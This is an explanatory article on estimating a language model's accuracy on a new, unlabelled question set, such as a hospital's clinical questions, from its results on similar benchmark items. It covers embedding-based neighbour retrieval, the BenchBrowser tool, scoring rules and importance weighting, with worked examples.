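# Predicting a model's results on a new evaluation set from similar benchmark tasks

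## What is being predicted, and why similar tasks might help

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and AI companies run language models on benchmarks and publish the results, sometimes question by question. Evaluators can use these results to estimate how a model will do on a new set of tasks without fully testing it on them. They find the benchmark questions that most resemble the new tasks and use the model's results on those questions as a stand-in.

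Suppose a hospital collects 2,000 clinical questions from its staff and wants to know how well a particular model answers them. The questions have no answer key, but the model already has results on public medical exams and many other benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* lists hospitals among the intended users of predictions for cases like this. Entrants in the contest, which is part of a large machine-learning conference, write programs that estimate the probability that an AI system will answer each question of an unseen benchmark correctly.

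### The cost of a direct test

To test the model directly, the hospital needs to run it on the questions and have someone grade its answers against reference answers or marking criteria. Writing those answers or criteria is expensive for clinical questions. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics, which are weighted lists of what a good answer must contain, for medical notes drafted by an AI system. They spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes each, which comes to about $29.50 per rubric at $100 an hour. At the same rate, the hospital's 2,000 questions would take 590 hours and $59,000 before any grading, though short factual questions should need less.

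Grading by physicians adds to the cost. For the benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), nine physicians each graded answers to 1,000 questions and a tenth physician settled ties, to cover 3,800 questions with five model answers each.

Language models can do some of this work much more cheaply. Shah and colleagues paid about two cents for each model-written rubric. In their later experiments, these rubrics agreed with a clinician's ranking of the notes about as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. This weakens the cost argument, but the hospital would still need some clinician-written criteria to check the model-written ones.

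Running a model costs little when it only has to answer questions, but much more when it works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and one over SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of testing nine models on nine agent benchmarks at about $40,000. It also reports that evaluators can make ordinary question sets 100 to 200 times smaller and still rank models in nearly the same order, but can make agent benchmarks only 2 to 3.5 times smaller.

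Such shrinking is an obvious alternative to predicting from similar tasks, but it does not fit the hospital's case well. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) point out in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* that methods that work from a few questions usually need questions on which many models already have results, and no model has a result on any of the hospital's questions.

### Items, embeddings and neighbours

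The target set is the hospital's 2,000 new questions, on which it wants to know how well the model performs. The source pool contains the benchmark questions for which the model's results are already known. An item is a single question or task in either group.

An embedding model can be used to find source items that resemble a target item. It turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), a study of models that predict their own accuracy, uses an embedding model that turns each exam question and its answer options into a vector of 1,024 numbers.

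The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b one multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose a target question about the dose of a blood thinner has the two-dimensional embedding (3, 4), a benchmark question about another blood thinner has (4, 3), and one about contract law has (4, −3). Each vector has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. The cosine similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96 between the two medical questions and (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0 between the target question and the legal one. Doubling the second medical question's embedding to (8, 6) would leave the similarity at 0.96, because only direction matters. Many papers instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. The distances here are 0.04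 and 1.

Nearest-neighbour prediction averages the model's results on the k source items closest to a target item, called its neighbours, where k is chosen in advance. If k is 5 and the model answered four of the five neighbours correctly, the estimate for the target item is 80%. More elaborate formulas give closer neighbours more weight. The average of these estimates over all 2,000 questions predicts the model's score on the target set.

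### Item success, scores and rankings

A prediction method can be good for one purpose and useless for another. A hospital, for example, may want to know which questions a model will get wrong, so that clinicians can handle those themselves. It may want to know whether a model will reach the minimum score it requires, say 80%. Or it may want to choose the best of three models.

A prediction for one item is a probability, and Stanford AIMS Lab judges such predictions by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A perfect score is 0, and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a program predicts 70% for every one of the hospital's 2,000 questions, and the model answers 1,400 correctly. The predicted score for the whole set is exactly right, but the program's Brier score is 0.21,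 not much better than the constant guess, because it doesn't identify which 600 questions the model will miss.

The standard measure for score prediction is mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and actual scores. The standard measure for rankings is rank correlation, which runs from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order). One form, Kendall's tau, is the number of model pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Another, Spearman's rho, is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on the models' ranks instead of their scores. If a prediction for three models swaps the top two, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, and rho is 0.5.

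These invented scores show how far the measures can diverge:

| Model | Predicted score | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| B | 78 | 63 | 15 |
| C | 70 | 55 | 15 |

Every prediction is 15 points too high, so the mean absolute error is 15, but the order is right, so tau and rho are both 1. A hospital that wanted the best of the three models would choose correctly, but one that required at least 80% would approve model A, which actually scores only 70%. Predictions can also be close to the actual scores but in the wrong order. If the actual scores were 70, 69 and 68 and the predictions were 68, 69 and 70, the mean absolute error would be only 1.3 points, but tau would be −1. The number of models also matters, because three models have only six possible orders, so a random guess gets a perfect tau one time in six.

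Real evaluations can also agree on how models rank while differing on individual results. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) graded 18 models on 79 health consultations with two sets of criteria. One was a machine translation of an existing benchmark's rubrics into Japanese, and the other was a version that physicians had adapted to Japanese medicine. The two rankings of the models had a tau of 0.817, which means that only 14 of the 153 pairs of models changed order, if there were no ties. But the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria that the physicians had modified, compared with 7.3% when the researchers repeated the grading. The difference between the rubrics would therefore hardly affect which model someone chose, but it would often mislead anyone looking for a model's particular mistakes.

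Rankings are easier to predict partly because some models are stronger than others at nearly everything. Shan and colleagues asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast results on five large benchmarks. On four of them, its forecasts explained 69 to 91% of the differences between AI systems, but its question ratings explained only 7 to 42% of the differences in question difficulty. In another of their tests, published scores on other benchmarks alone put 83% of pairs of recently released systems in the right order. A good ranking from retrieved neighbours is therefore weak evidence that the neighbours' similarity helped, unless randomly chosen source items rank the models worse.

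### The assumption that close texts have close results

Nearest-neighbour prediction assumes that a model will get similar results on items with similar texts. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), whose tool *BenchBrowser* retrieves benchmark items for a use described in plain words, call it "perilous" to treat public benchmarks as reliable proxies for a specific use. The assumption is still somewhat plausible, because questions on the same subject draw on overlapping knowledge. A model that has learned how one blood thinner interacts with common drugs, for example, has probably learned about others.

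Tasks with similar wording can differ in difficulty, which is one reason a model's results on them can differ. "What is 12 × 13?" and "What is 48,391 × 77,206?" are nearly the same text, but a model without a calculator may well get the first right and the second wrong. Similarly, adding a clause about kidney failure or pregnancy can make a clinical question much harder while barely changing its embedding.

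Tasks on the same subject can have different answer formats. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* includes versions of the same questions with four and ten answer options. The two versions of a question have similar embeddings, but pure guessing succeeds 25% of the time with four options and 10% with ten. Diddee and colleagues found a more drastic case among items about Hinduism, where models that ranked at the top on multiple-choice questions could fall nearly to the bottom on items that asked them to complete a text.

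Two tasks may have identical text but different scoring rules. In 44 of the 79 consultations that Hisada and colleagues used, the two versions of the benchmark had the same conversation and differed only in their marking criteria, so any embedding of the conversation would be the same for both. An answer that correctly tells a Japanese patient to call 119 in an emergency can lose credit under criteria that expect another country's number.

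Finally, the source pool may contain nothing comparable to the target task, and a nearest-neighbour search will still return k items. When Diddee and colleagues searched a database of 70,000 benchmark items for tests of writing a Python function, a language model judged 86.7% of the retrieved items relevant, compared with 10.0% when the language was Go. An average over the neighbours of a Go task would mostly reflect results on irrelevant items, but it would look no different from a reliable estimate. Other differences between the source pool and the target set, known together as domain shift, can also make predictions unreliable.

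One early result suggests that closeness alone helps only a little in predicting scores. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, embedded written descriptions of test tasks and predicted the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from the nearest descriptions. On results from 2025, the mean absolute error was 21.2 points, against 23.0 for predicting the overall average for every task. This setting is harder than the hospital's because the method compared descriptions instead of questions, and the scores came from hundreds of papers with different metrics. But GPT-5, given the same descriptions, had an error of 14.8 points. Either the descriptions held useful information that the distances between embeddings missed, or GPT-5 used information from outside them about how such tests turn out.

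### History: early task embeddings

An early example of choosing by closeness between task embeddings comes from computer vision, where the aim was different. In *TASK2VEC* (2019), Achille, Lam and colleagues embedded 1,460 image-classification tasks to pick a suitable pretrained network for each new task from a library of 156, without trying them all. They passed a task's images through one fixed network, retrained only its last layer on the task's labels, and measured how strongly the output depended on each of the network's filters. These sensitivities, an approximation to the Fisher information, formed the task's embedding.

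Choosing a network by task closeness alone gave mixed results. On 50 species-classification tasks, the network trained on the closest task had an error 42.5% higher than the best possible choice, compared with 30.2% higher for always using one general-purpose network. On a more varied mix of tasks, choosing by closeness beat always using the general network. Closeness became a better guide on the species tasks when Achille and colleagues adjusted the distance to favour networks trained on more complex tasks, which cut the excess error to 10.0%. Their embedding also used the tasks' labels, which the hospital lacks. When they embedded tasks from the images alone, tasks that involved predicting different things about the same clothing photographs fell into a single cluster.

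Later researchers applied the idea to language. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Analysis and Prediction of NLP Models via Task Embeddings*, trained one network on 101 language tasks, learned a vector for each, and showed how to predict a new task's vector from its known properties, without annotated examples. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, predicted scores from 56,143 past results in the BIG-bench benchmark collection. One of their methods averaged a model's results on similar tasks. A small neural network that learned its own representation of the tasks did far better, and explained more than 95% of the variation in scores when they withheld results at random. That figure fell to 86% when they withheld every result that paired certain model families with certain tasks. Even then, the network could learn from other families' results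 on those tasks, but no such results exist for the hospital's questions.

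## Retrieving similar benchmark items

An evaluator looking for neighbours for a target set has to decide what to embed, which embedding model to use, how many neighbours to keep and whether to discard poor matches. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from work on routers, which are programs that pick one of several language models to answer each question. Many routers look up how each model did on similar past questions, which is also a form of nearest-neighbour prediction.

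### What to embed

The most direct option is to embed every item separately. *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets* (Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues, 2023) embeds questions from 29 datasets on which 18 open models had results. It predicts whether a model will answer a new question correctly from the model's results on the five questions with the closest embeddings. It embeds only the questions, not the reference answers, so the method also works on a new evaluation set without an answer key. For each dataset, it also measures the distance between that dataset's questions and those of all the other datasets combined, and uses this distance to estimate how far to trust the predictions for that dataset.

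Another option is to represent a whole dataset by the average of its items' vectors. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) does this for collections of time series, which are sequences of measurements. Averaging reduces the computation needed for the search but hides differences between items. Suppose half of the hospital's questions concern drug doses and have the embedding (1, 0), while the other half concern discharge letters and have the embedding (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5). Its cosine similarity to either kind of question is only 0.71, but its similarity to a benchmark question at (1, 1) is 1, even though that question may concern neither doses nor letters. Searching item by item would find separate neighbours for each half.

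The evaluator can also embed a written description of the task. Gusev and Zaytsev tried this on 57 language datasets, with descriptions that covered the type of task, the input format, the subject and the language. To find a few datasets that would rank models in the same order as the whole collection, they chose ones whose description embeddings were far apart. Spearman's rho between the resulting ranking and the full ranking averaged about 0.96 over selections of 2 to 20 datasets, compared with 0.93 for random selections. Simple facts such as dataset size and text length were less useful. For recommender systems, where the vectors came from statistics about users and products, the same approach ranked models no better than random selection.

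Descriptions seem less useful for predicting scores. As described in the previous section, Park and colleagues found that averaging the scores of the nearest descriptions predicted results only slightly better than the overall average did. The averaging was probably not the main problem, because a more elaborate statistical method applied to the same embeddings had an error of 21.4 points, compared with 21.2 for averaging. The descriptions may have left out too much. Human reviewers who checked 60 of them gave 3.94 out of 5 for preserving detail, the lowest of their three quality ratings.

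The hospital has 2,000 questions, so it has little reason to embed a description or an average. A description is more useful to someone who knows what a model will be used for but has not yet collected questions.

### Which embedding model

The choice of embedding model can make a large difference when the search starts from a description. Diddee and colleagues compared several models for their BenchBrowser tool by precision at 20, the share of 20 retrieved items that a language model judged at least partly relevant. The widely used bge-base reached 20.8%, and bge-en-icl, which they adopted, reached 69.4%. Bge-en-icl also takes an instruction and a few examples of good matches, such as the use "Star Gazing" paired with the item "The Big Dipper is a constellation."

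They also tried a reranker, a model that reads the description and a candidate item together instead of comparing separately computed vectors. It reached 66.4% but took 14 seconds per search, compared with one second for bge-en-icl.

The embedding model has made much less difference in routing. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods with six embedding models on five collections of questions. For an average method, the standard deviation of accuracy across embedding models was between 0.07 and 0.65 percentage points, depending on the collection. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) found only a modest improvement from replacing BERT, an older language model, with newer embeddings.

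One likely reason for the contrast is that routers compare questions with other questions, often from the same benchmark, so even a weak embedding model can find a close match. BenchBrowser has to match a short description with items that look nothing like it.

Lu and colleagues suggest that routing accuracy may be stable because routers mostly learn which models are strong overall, and they can learn that from almost any set of neighbours. Nearest-neighbour routing was among the two best methods on all five collections, but even the best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an ideal router, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one. Stable routing accuracy is therefore poor evidence that different embedding models find equally informative neighbours.

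### How many neighbours

A small k makes each estimate noisy. If a model succeeds on half of all items of a certain kind, the standard error of its average score on k independent items is √(0.5 × 0.5 / k). That is 22 percentage points for five neighbours, 16 for ten and 5 for a hundred. A large k reduces this noise but can bring in irrelevant items, since the hundredth neighbour of a question about blood thinners may be about something else.

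Li compared 10 and 100 neighbours on ten routing tests, using a score that combines answer quality with cost. The average score rose from 49.2 with 10 neighbours to 52.7 with 100, on a scale where random choice scored 40.4 and perfect choice 64.9. Most of the gain came from three tests built on one leaderboard. In one of these, the router chose among Qwen2.5 models and scored 39.7 with 10 neighbours, below the 42.0 for random choice, and 56.2 with 100. On three other tests the difference was at most 0.05 points. Using 100 neighbours also worked better when the stored and new questions came from different datasets, scoring 73.9 compared with 70.4 for 10.

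These results support using a larger k than the five that Shnitzer and colleagues used, but only where the source pool has enough comparable items. When Diddee and colleagues retrieved more items, the share of relevant ones stayed fairly stable for broad subjects and skills but fell more sharply for specific applications. An evaluator can choose k by holding out some source items, trying several values of k to predict the model's results on them from the remaining items, and keeping the value with the smallest error. Holding out a whole benchmark is safer, because items from the same benchmark are often unusually alike.

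### BenchBrowser's search texts

BenchBrowser is for people who can describe a use but may not have their own test questions. Its database holds about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites, including school mathematics, university exam subjects, programming and open-ended requests. The tool turns the description into one or more search texts. It embeds these, fetches the k closest items for each, merges the results and keeps the k most similar. A language model then removes clearly off-topic items.

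Searching with the description itself has two drawbacks. Benchmark items rarely contain the name of the ability they test. For example, an item that tests whether a model can identify who "she" refers to will not contain the phrase "pronoun resolution". The description also lacks signs of the item's format, such as answer options or a blank to fill in.

Diddee and colleagues tested four kinds of search text. Their example was a request about "understanding geopolitical tensions in Southeast Asia":

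| Kind of search text | How BenchBrowser produces it | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Uses the request unchanged | The request itself |
| Rephrasing | A language model lists three subtopics or component skills | Maritime disputes, regional diplomacy, rivalry between the US and China |
| Example synthesis | A language model writes three short test questions in different formats | An essay question, a multiple-choice question and a fill-in-the-blank question |
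| Shorthand | A language model reduces the request to a skill and a few keywords | geopolitical_analysis & southeast_asia & international_relations |

Searching with a shorthand query only works if the items in the database are also in shorthand. Diddee and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini convert 5,000 items, then trained a smaller model on those conversions to convert the rest. For example, a trivia question about the Mongol invasions of Europe became "factual_recall & historical_figures & mongols".

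Example synthesis resembles an older technique from document search. In *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) had a language model answer a search query with an invented document, then looked for real documents with similar embeddings. The invented document could contain false details, but the embedding was too compressed to keep most of them. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) explains that this helps because the search compares documents with each other instead of with a query. Similarly, an invented exam question shares the subject, format and phrasing of real exam questions, so its embedding should lie closer to theirs than the embedding of a bare request would. The invented question doesn't need an answer. The hospital can skip this step because its own questions already have the right form.

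Diddee and colleagues measured precision at 20 on three sets of requests: topics such as law, skills such as creative writing, and applications such as studying for the SAT, a US college admissions test. For comparison, they retrieved items at random and with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method.

| Search method | Topics | Skills | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.4% | 31.0% | 4.5% |
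| Keyword (BM25) | 52.9% | 65.4% | 32.0% |
| Original | 76.3% | 76.8% | 57.2% |
| Rephrasing | 81.2% | 77.5% | 56.3% |
| Shorthand | 88.4% | 81.5% | 57.2% |
| Example synthesis | 89.0% | 83.7% | 56.0% |

Invented questions beat the unchanged request by 12.7 points on topics and 6.9 on skills, but were 1.2 points worse on applications. Diddee and colleagues attribute the weak results on applications to the requests, which often combine a subject, a type of user and a format that few benchmark items share.

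The standard for relevance is loose. Nearly a third of randomly chosen items counted as relevant to a typical topic or skill, partly because the measure includes partial relevance. A skill such as reasoning is also so broad that many benchmark items relate to it.

### Filtering and the human check

The filter uses GPT-5 mini to check whether an item draws on the knowledge and skills the use requires, and whether success on it would be evidence of competence. Diddee and colleagues intended the filter to remove only the most obvious mismatches, because users may disagree about what is relevant to them.

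It is hard to tell how much the filter helps, because Diddee and colleagues rated the items before filtering with more lenient instructions, which makes the two sets of ratings incomparable. GPT-5 mini also wrote the invented questions, filtered the results and judged the final precision, which may have favoured items that match how it rates relevance. As a check, the researchers repeated the judging with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The two models' precision figures had a Spearman's rho of 0.795, but Gemini rated about 49% of items fully relevant, compared with 57% for GPT-5 mini.

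They also recruited ten people with experience in language-processing research, who made 4,260 judgments on 71 requests. Three people rated each of the 20 items retrieved for each request. The table gives average ratings, with 1 for relevant, 0.5 for partly relevant and 0 for irrelevant. The last column is Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among the human raters. It is 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

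| Set of requests | People | Language model | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Skills | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Applications | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Novel | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Known validation | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

The first three rows overstate the tool's precision, since people rated only the ten requests in each set on which the language model had found the highest precision. The other two sets had no such selection. The novel requests came from language-processing researchers, and the human and model averages for them were similar. The known-validation requests each described the purpose of an existing benchmark, such as estimating the nutritional content of meals. On these, the model's average was 0.88 and the human average was 0.58.

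Diddee and colleagues trace most of that gap to six requests that each condensed an unusual benchmark into a phrase. One benchmark tests whether a model can find what unites several seemingly unrelated things. Its request was "identifying the underlying concept for a given set of items", which people read in different and often narrower ways. The retrieval method may therefore not be at fault, but a user who describes a specialised need in one line could have the same problem.

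Agreement among people was low partly because some raters were stricter than others. Most of their disagreements were between relevant and partly relevant. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all ratings are the same, as they were for topics. But some disagreements were about what a request covered. For the request "Learn Differential Equations", the search returned a Spanish-language item that asked for the antiderivative of a function. One rater accepted it because solving differential equations requires antiderivatives. Another rejected it because it tested translation and general mathematics, not differential equations. Choosing between these readings determines which results are averaged to predict a model's performance.

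### When few relevant items come back

Diddee and colleagues then used BenchBrowser to look for coverage gaps. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 120 requests in 20 groups, with the requests in each group differing in only one respect, and counted only fully relevant items. One group asked for items on writing a function in different programming languages. The share of relevant items was 0.867 for Python and 0.100 for Go, as reported earlier, and 0.741 for C++, 0.478 for Rust, 0.346 for JavaScript and 0.286 for Java. In the debugging group, it was 0.867 for syntax errors, 0.393 for security vulnerabilities and 0.269 for memory leaks. A model could therefore have an excellent debugging score without much evidence that it can find a memory leak.

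A keyword search that accepted only items naming the exact variant showed similar disparities, so the benchmarks probably lack such items, rather than the embeddings failing to find them. The percentages still do not measure how many items exist, and some may be too high. For instance, the judge may have accepted Python problems as relevant to C++.

Suppose the hospital searches for items on drug doses for premature babies and only two of the 20 results are relevant. The model's success rate on those two can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and its average over all 20 would mostly reflect other subjects. The hospital should first try other search texts and a keyword search, in case the original search missed relevant items. If these find nothing better, it should conclude that the source pool contains little evidence about this part of its target set. The hospital would then have to grade some of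 the model's answers directly, because a lack of similar items doesn't show whether the model is good or bad at these questions.

Nobody can read the neighbours of all 2,000 questions, so the hospital also needs an automatic warning of poor coverage. Li suggests checking the distance from each new question to its k-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is much larger than usual among the stored questions, the pool probably has few comparable questions. A filter that leaves few or no items can give a similar warning. A short distance is weaker evidence of good coverage, because a request to write a function in Go may lie close to many requests to write the same function in Python.

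All these relevance figures measure whether an item appears to test the right thing, but a model may still do much better or worse on it than on the target. Diddee and colleagues found that items people considered relevant sometimes ranked models quite differently from the benchmark made for that use. Embeddings may also miss difficulty. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tests whether embeddings can predict the difficulty of tasks from 17 benchmarks. Spearman's rho between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.107 when similar tasks were available for training, and 0.017 when the whole benchmark was new. The length of the task text alone did better on new benchmarks, with a rho of 0.101. The method fitted a linear formula to the embeddings instead of averaging neighbours, and stronger embedding models might do better.

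## Turning neighbours' results into an estimate

Once the hospital has found neighbours for its questions, it has to turn the model's results on those neighbours into an estimate. The method comes from Shnitzer and colleagues, who proposed three scoring rules for it in 2023. They wanted to pick the best model for a new dataset, not to forecast a model's exact score, and their third rule is better suited to choosing a model than to producing the estimate the hospital needs.

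### Averaging and counting

Let g(x) be the model's success rate on the k source items closest to target question x. With five neighbours, g(x) can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. For datasets that grade answers on a scale, the researchers first use a cut-off to turn each grade into a success or a failure.

The first rule, S1, is the simple nearest-neighbour prediction from the first section, written as a formula for n target questions:

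S1 = (g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ)) / n

The second rule predicts that the model will answer a target question x correctly if the success rate g(x) is above 0.5, and otherwise that it will not. The resulting estimate, S2, is the share of target questions that the model is predicted to answer correctly.

Suppose the target set has three questions, with neighbour success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. S1 is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.53. Two of the three rates are above 0.5, so S2 is 0.67.

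S2 treats a rate of 0.6 the same as a rate of 1, which seems wasteful. The argument for it is that S1 needs the rates to be accurate as probabilities, and earlier research had found that predicted probabilities often become inaccurate on unfamiliar data. A verdict can still be right when the probability behind it is wrong. But S2 can predict the score very badly. If every question has a neighbour success rate of 0.6 and the model answers 60% of them correctly, S1 correctly predicts 0.6, while S2 predicts 1.

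### Allowing for wrong verdicts

The third rule, S3, corrects S2 for the verdicts that are likely to be wrong. Let p be the expected accuracy of the verdicts on the target set, and assume that it is the same for every question. Among the questions with a favourable verdict, the model will answer a share p correctly. Among the others, it will answer a share 1 − p correctly, because those are the cases in which the unfavourable verdict is wrong. Adding the two groups gives:

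S3 = S2 × p + (1 − S2) × (1 − p)

In the example, an accuracy of 0.9 gives S3 = 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.1 = 0.63. With an accuracy of 0.59, the average in Shnitzer and colleagues' tests, S3 is only 0.53.

Rearranging the formula makes its effect easier to see:

S3 = 0.5 + (2p − 1) × (S2 − 0.5)

If p is 1, S3 equals S2. As p falls, S3 moves towards 0.5. At p = 0.5 the second term is zero, so every model scores 0.5, whatever its neighbours' results. This makes sense for choosing a model, because verdicts that are right half the time give no reason to prefer one model to another.

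If p is above 0.5 and the same for all models, S3 ranks them in the same order as S2. The order can change only because the researchers estimate p separately for each model. For example, a model with S2 = 0.8 and p = 0.6 gets an S3 of 0.56, while a model with S2 = 0.7 and p = 0.9 gets 0.66 and overtakes it.

For score prediction, pulling every estimate towards 50% is hard to justify. If a model averages 85% across the source pool and the neighbouring tasks are uninformative, 85% is probably a better guess than 50%.

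Assuming that both kinds of verdict are equally accurate can also cause large errors. Suppose that two thirds of the verdicts are favourable and 90% of those are right, but only half of the unfavourable ones are. The model's true score is 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.77. The overall accuracy of the verdicts, p, is also 0.77, but even with this correct value, S3 is 0.59, which is 18 points too low. This error is especially likely for strong models, since they often succeed on questions that resemble their past failures.

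### Estimating the accuracy of the verdicts

Without an answer key, the hospital has to estimate p. Shnitzer and colleagues do this with the dataset distance from the previous section. For each target question, they average the cosine distances to its 19 nearest source items, then average the results over all the questions to get a single distance, u.

To learn how accuracy depends on distance, they use datasets on which they already know the model's results:

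1. They remove one dataset from the pool and measure its distance u from the remaining datasets.
2. They predict the model's result on each of its questions from neighbours in the remaining datasets.
3. They compare these verdicts with the actual results and record the accuracy alongside the distance.
4. They put the dataset back and repeat the process with the next one.

In other runs, the researchers returned some of the removed dataset's items to the pool to get examples at shorter distances. They used 28 datasets, 15 settings for the share returned and 10 repetitions of each combination, which gave 4,200 pairs of distance and accuracy for every model.

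The estimate of p for a new target is a weighted average of the recorded accuracies. An accuracy recorded at distance v gets the weight exp(−(u − v)² / (2 × 0.09²)), so datasets at about the same distance as the target count most. Suppose the target's distance is 0.40 and there are three recorded pairs:

| Distance of removed dataset | Accuracy of verdicts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
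| 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The weighted average is 0.65, and this becomes the target's p.

In the researchers' tests, the estimated p differed from the true accuracy by 0.116 on average. One reason may be that the 4,200 pairs come from only 28 datasets, which limits how much can be learned from them about new datasets. Distance is also a crude guide, since a set of Go tasks close to Python ones would get a high p.

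The weighted average is also weak when a target is farther away than any dataset in the pool. If the target in the example had a distance of 0.76, all three weights would be tiny, but the weight on the pair at 0.40 would still be by far the largest. The estimate of p would therefore be 0.60, the accuracy at the greatest recorded distance, although the true accuracy at 0.76 could well be lower.

### Falling back on the best model overall

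Shnitzer and colleagues choose the model with the best average over the source datasets by default. They switch to the model with the highest S3 only if that model has more than a 60% chance of beating the default on the target set.

They estimate this chance by simulation. For each target question, they draw a success or failure for each of the two models. The probability of success is p if the model's verdict is favourable and 1 − p if it is not. They repeat the simulation many times and count how often the challenger wins. When p is 0.5 for both models, the challenger wins about half the time, so the default stays.

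The rule becomes less cautious as the target set grows. Suppose p is 0.59 for both models and the draws are independent. With 40 questions, the size of the smallest datasets in the researchers' tests, the challenger's S3 must be about 2.8 points higher than the default's. With the hospital's 2,000 questions, a lead of about 0.4 points is enough. The simulation treats p as known, but an error of 0.116 in p can easily shift S3 by several points. A hospital using this rule should also vary p in the simulation or require a much larger lead.

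A default of this kind is hard to beat on new benchmarks. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested a router that chose a model for each question by averaging results on the question's 100 nearest neighbours. The researchers removed each benchmark in turn from two large collections and measured accuracy minus a penalty for the model's cost. The router scored 0.6615 on one collection and 0.7529 on the other, compared with 0.6618 and 0.7575 for always using the single model that did best on the remaining benchmarks.

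One likely reason is that a single benchmark supplied most of each question's neighbours (78% on average in one collection and 84% in the other), and it was rarely the benchmark that best predicted the differences between models. To spread the weight more widely, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise which source benchmark a question came from, then applied it to questions from the removed benchmark. If the classifier gives a hospital question a 60% chance of coming from a medical exam and a 40% chance of coming from a reading test, and a model averages 0.8 and 0.5 on these benchmarks, its estimate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. This method scored 0.7006 and 0.7603, better than both the neighbours and the single best model, with a large gain in the first collection and a small one in the second.

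### Fitting a formula instead of averaging

Another option is to fit a formula to all the source results at once. In *Representing LLMs in Prompt Semantic Task Space*, Kashani, Mendelson and Nemcovsky (2025) give each model a vector with as many entries as a question's embedding. They use the dot product of the two vectors to predict whether the model will answer the question correctly. They choose the model's vector so that the dot products come as close as possible to 1 for the source questions it answered correctly and −1 for the rest, with a penalty that keeps the vector's entries small.

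They compared this with S1, using five neighbours, on 112 models and more than 80 benchmarks. When the source and target questions could come from the same benchmarks, the correlation between estimated and actual benchmark scores was 0.95 for the fitted formula and 0.75 for S1. When the target benchmarks were new, the correlations were 0.88 for the formula and 0.69 for S1. These figures are for the larger of two embedding models, but the smaller one gave similar results.

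Correlation does not show that the predicted scores are at the right level. The hospital would have to convert the formula's output to a probability before using it to check whether a model reaches 80%. Using more than five neighbours might also have improved S1.

Other evidence suggests that fitting has a clearer advantage on new benchmarks than on familiar ones. Lu and colleagues compared neighbour averaging with 11 other routers on familiar benchmarks. The trained routers were about equally good at ranking the models that answered a question correctly above those that did not, and had no clear advantage on hard questions. But on held-out benchmarks, Torti and colleagues found that a linear method much like that of Kashani and colleagues scored 0.6796 and 0.7674, while neighbour averaging with the same embeddings scored 0.6615 and 0.7529. A fitted formula uses every source item, so it depends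 less on the closest benchmark.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting starts from the source items instead of the target questions. It gives a source item more weight when similar items are more common in the target set than in the source pool.

Suppose a test contains several kinds of question. Kind x makes up a share s(x) of the source pool and t(x) of the target set, and the model's success rate on it is f(x). The model's score on the target set is the sum of t(x) × f(x) over all kinds. Multiplying and dividing each term by s(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

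target score = sum of s(x) × [t(x) / s(x)] × f(x)

This is an average over the source pool in which each item of kind x has weight t(x) / s(x), so it predicts the target score from source results alone.

Suppose a model gets 90% of algebra questions right but only 40% of proofs. Half of the source pool is algebra, while the target set is mostly proofs:

| Kind | Success rate | Share of source | Share of target | Weight |
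|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Proofs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The plain average over the source pool is 0.65. The weighted estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.50, which is 0.15 lower.

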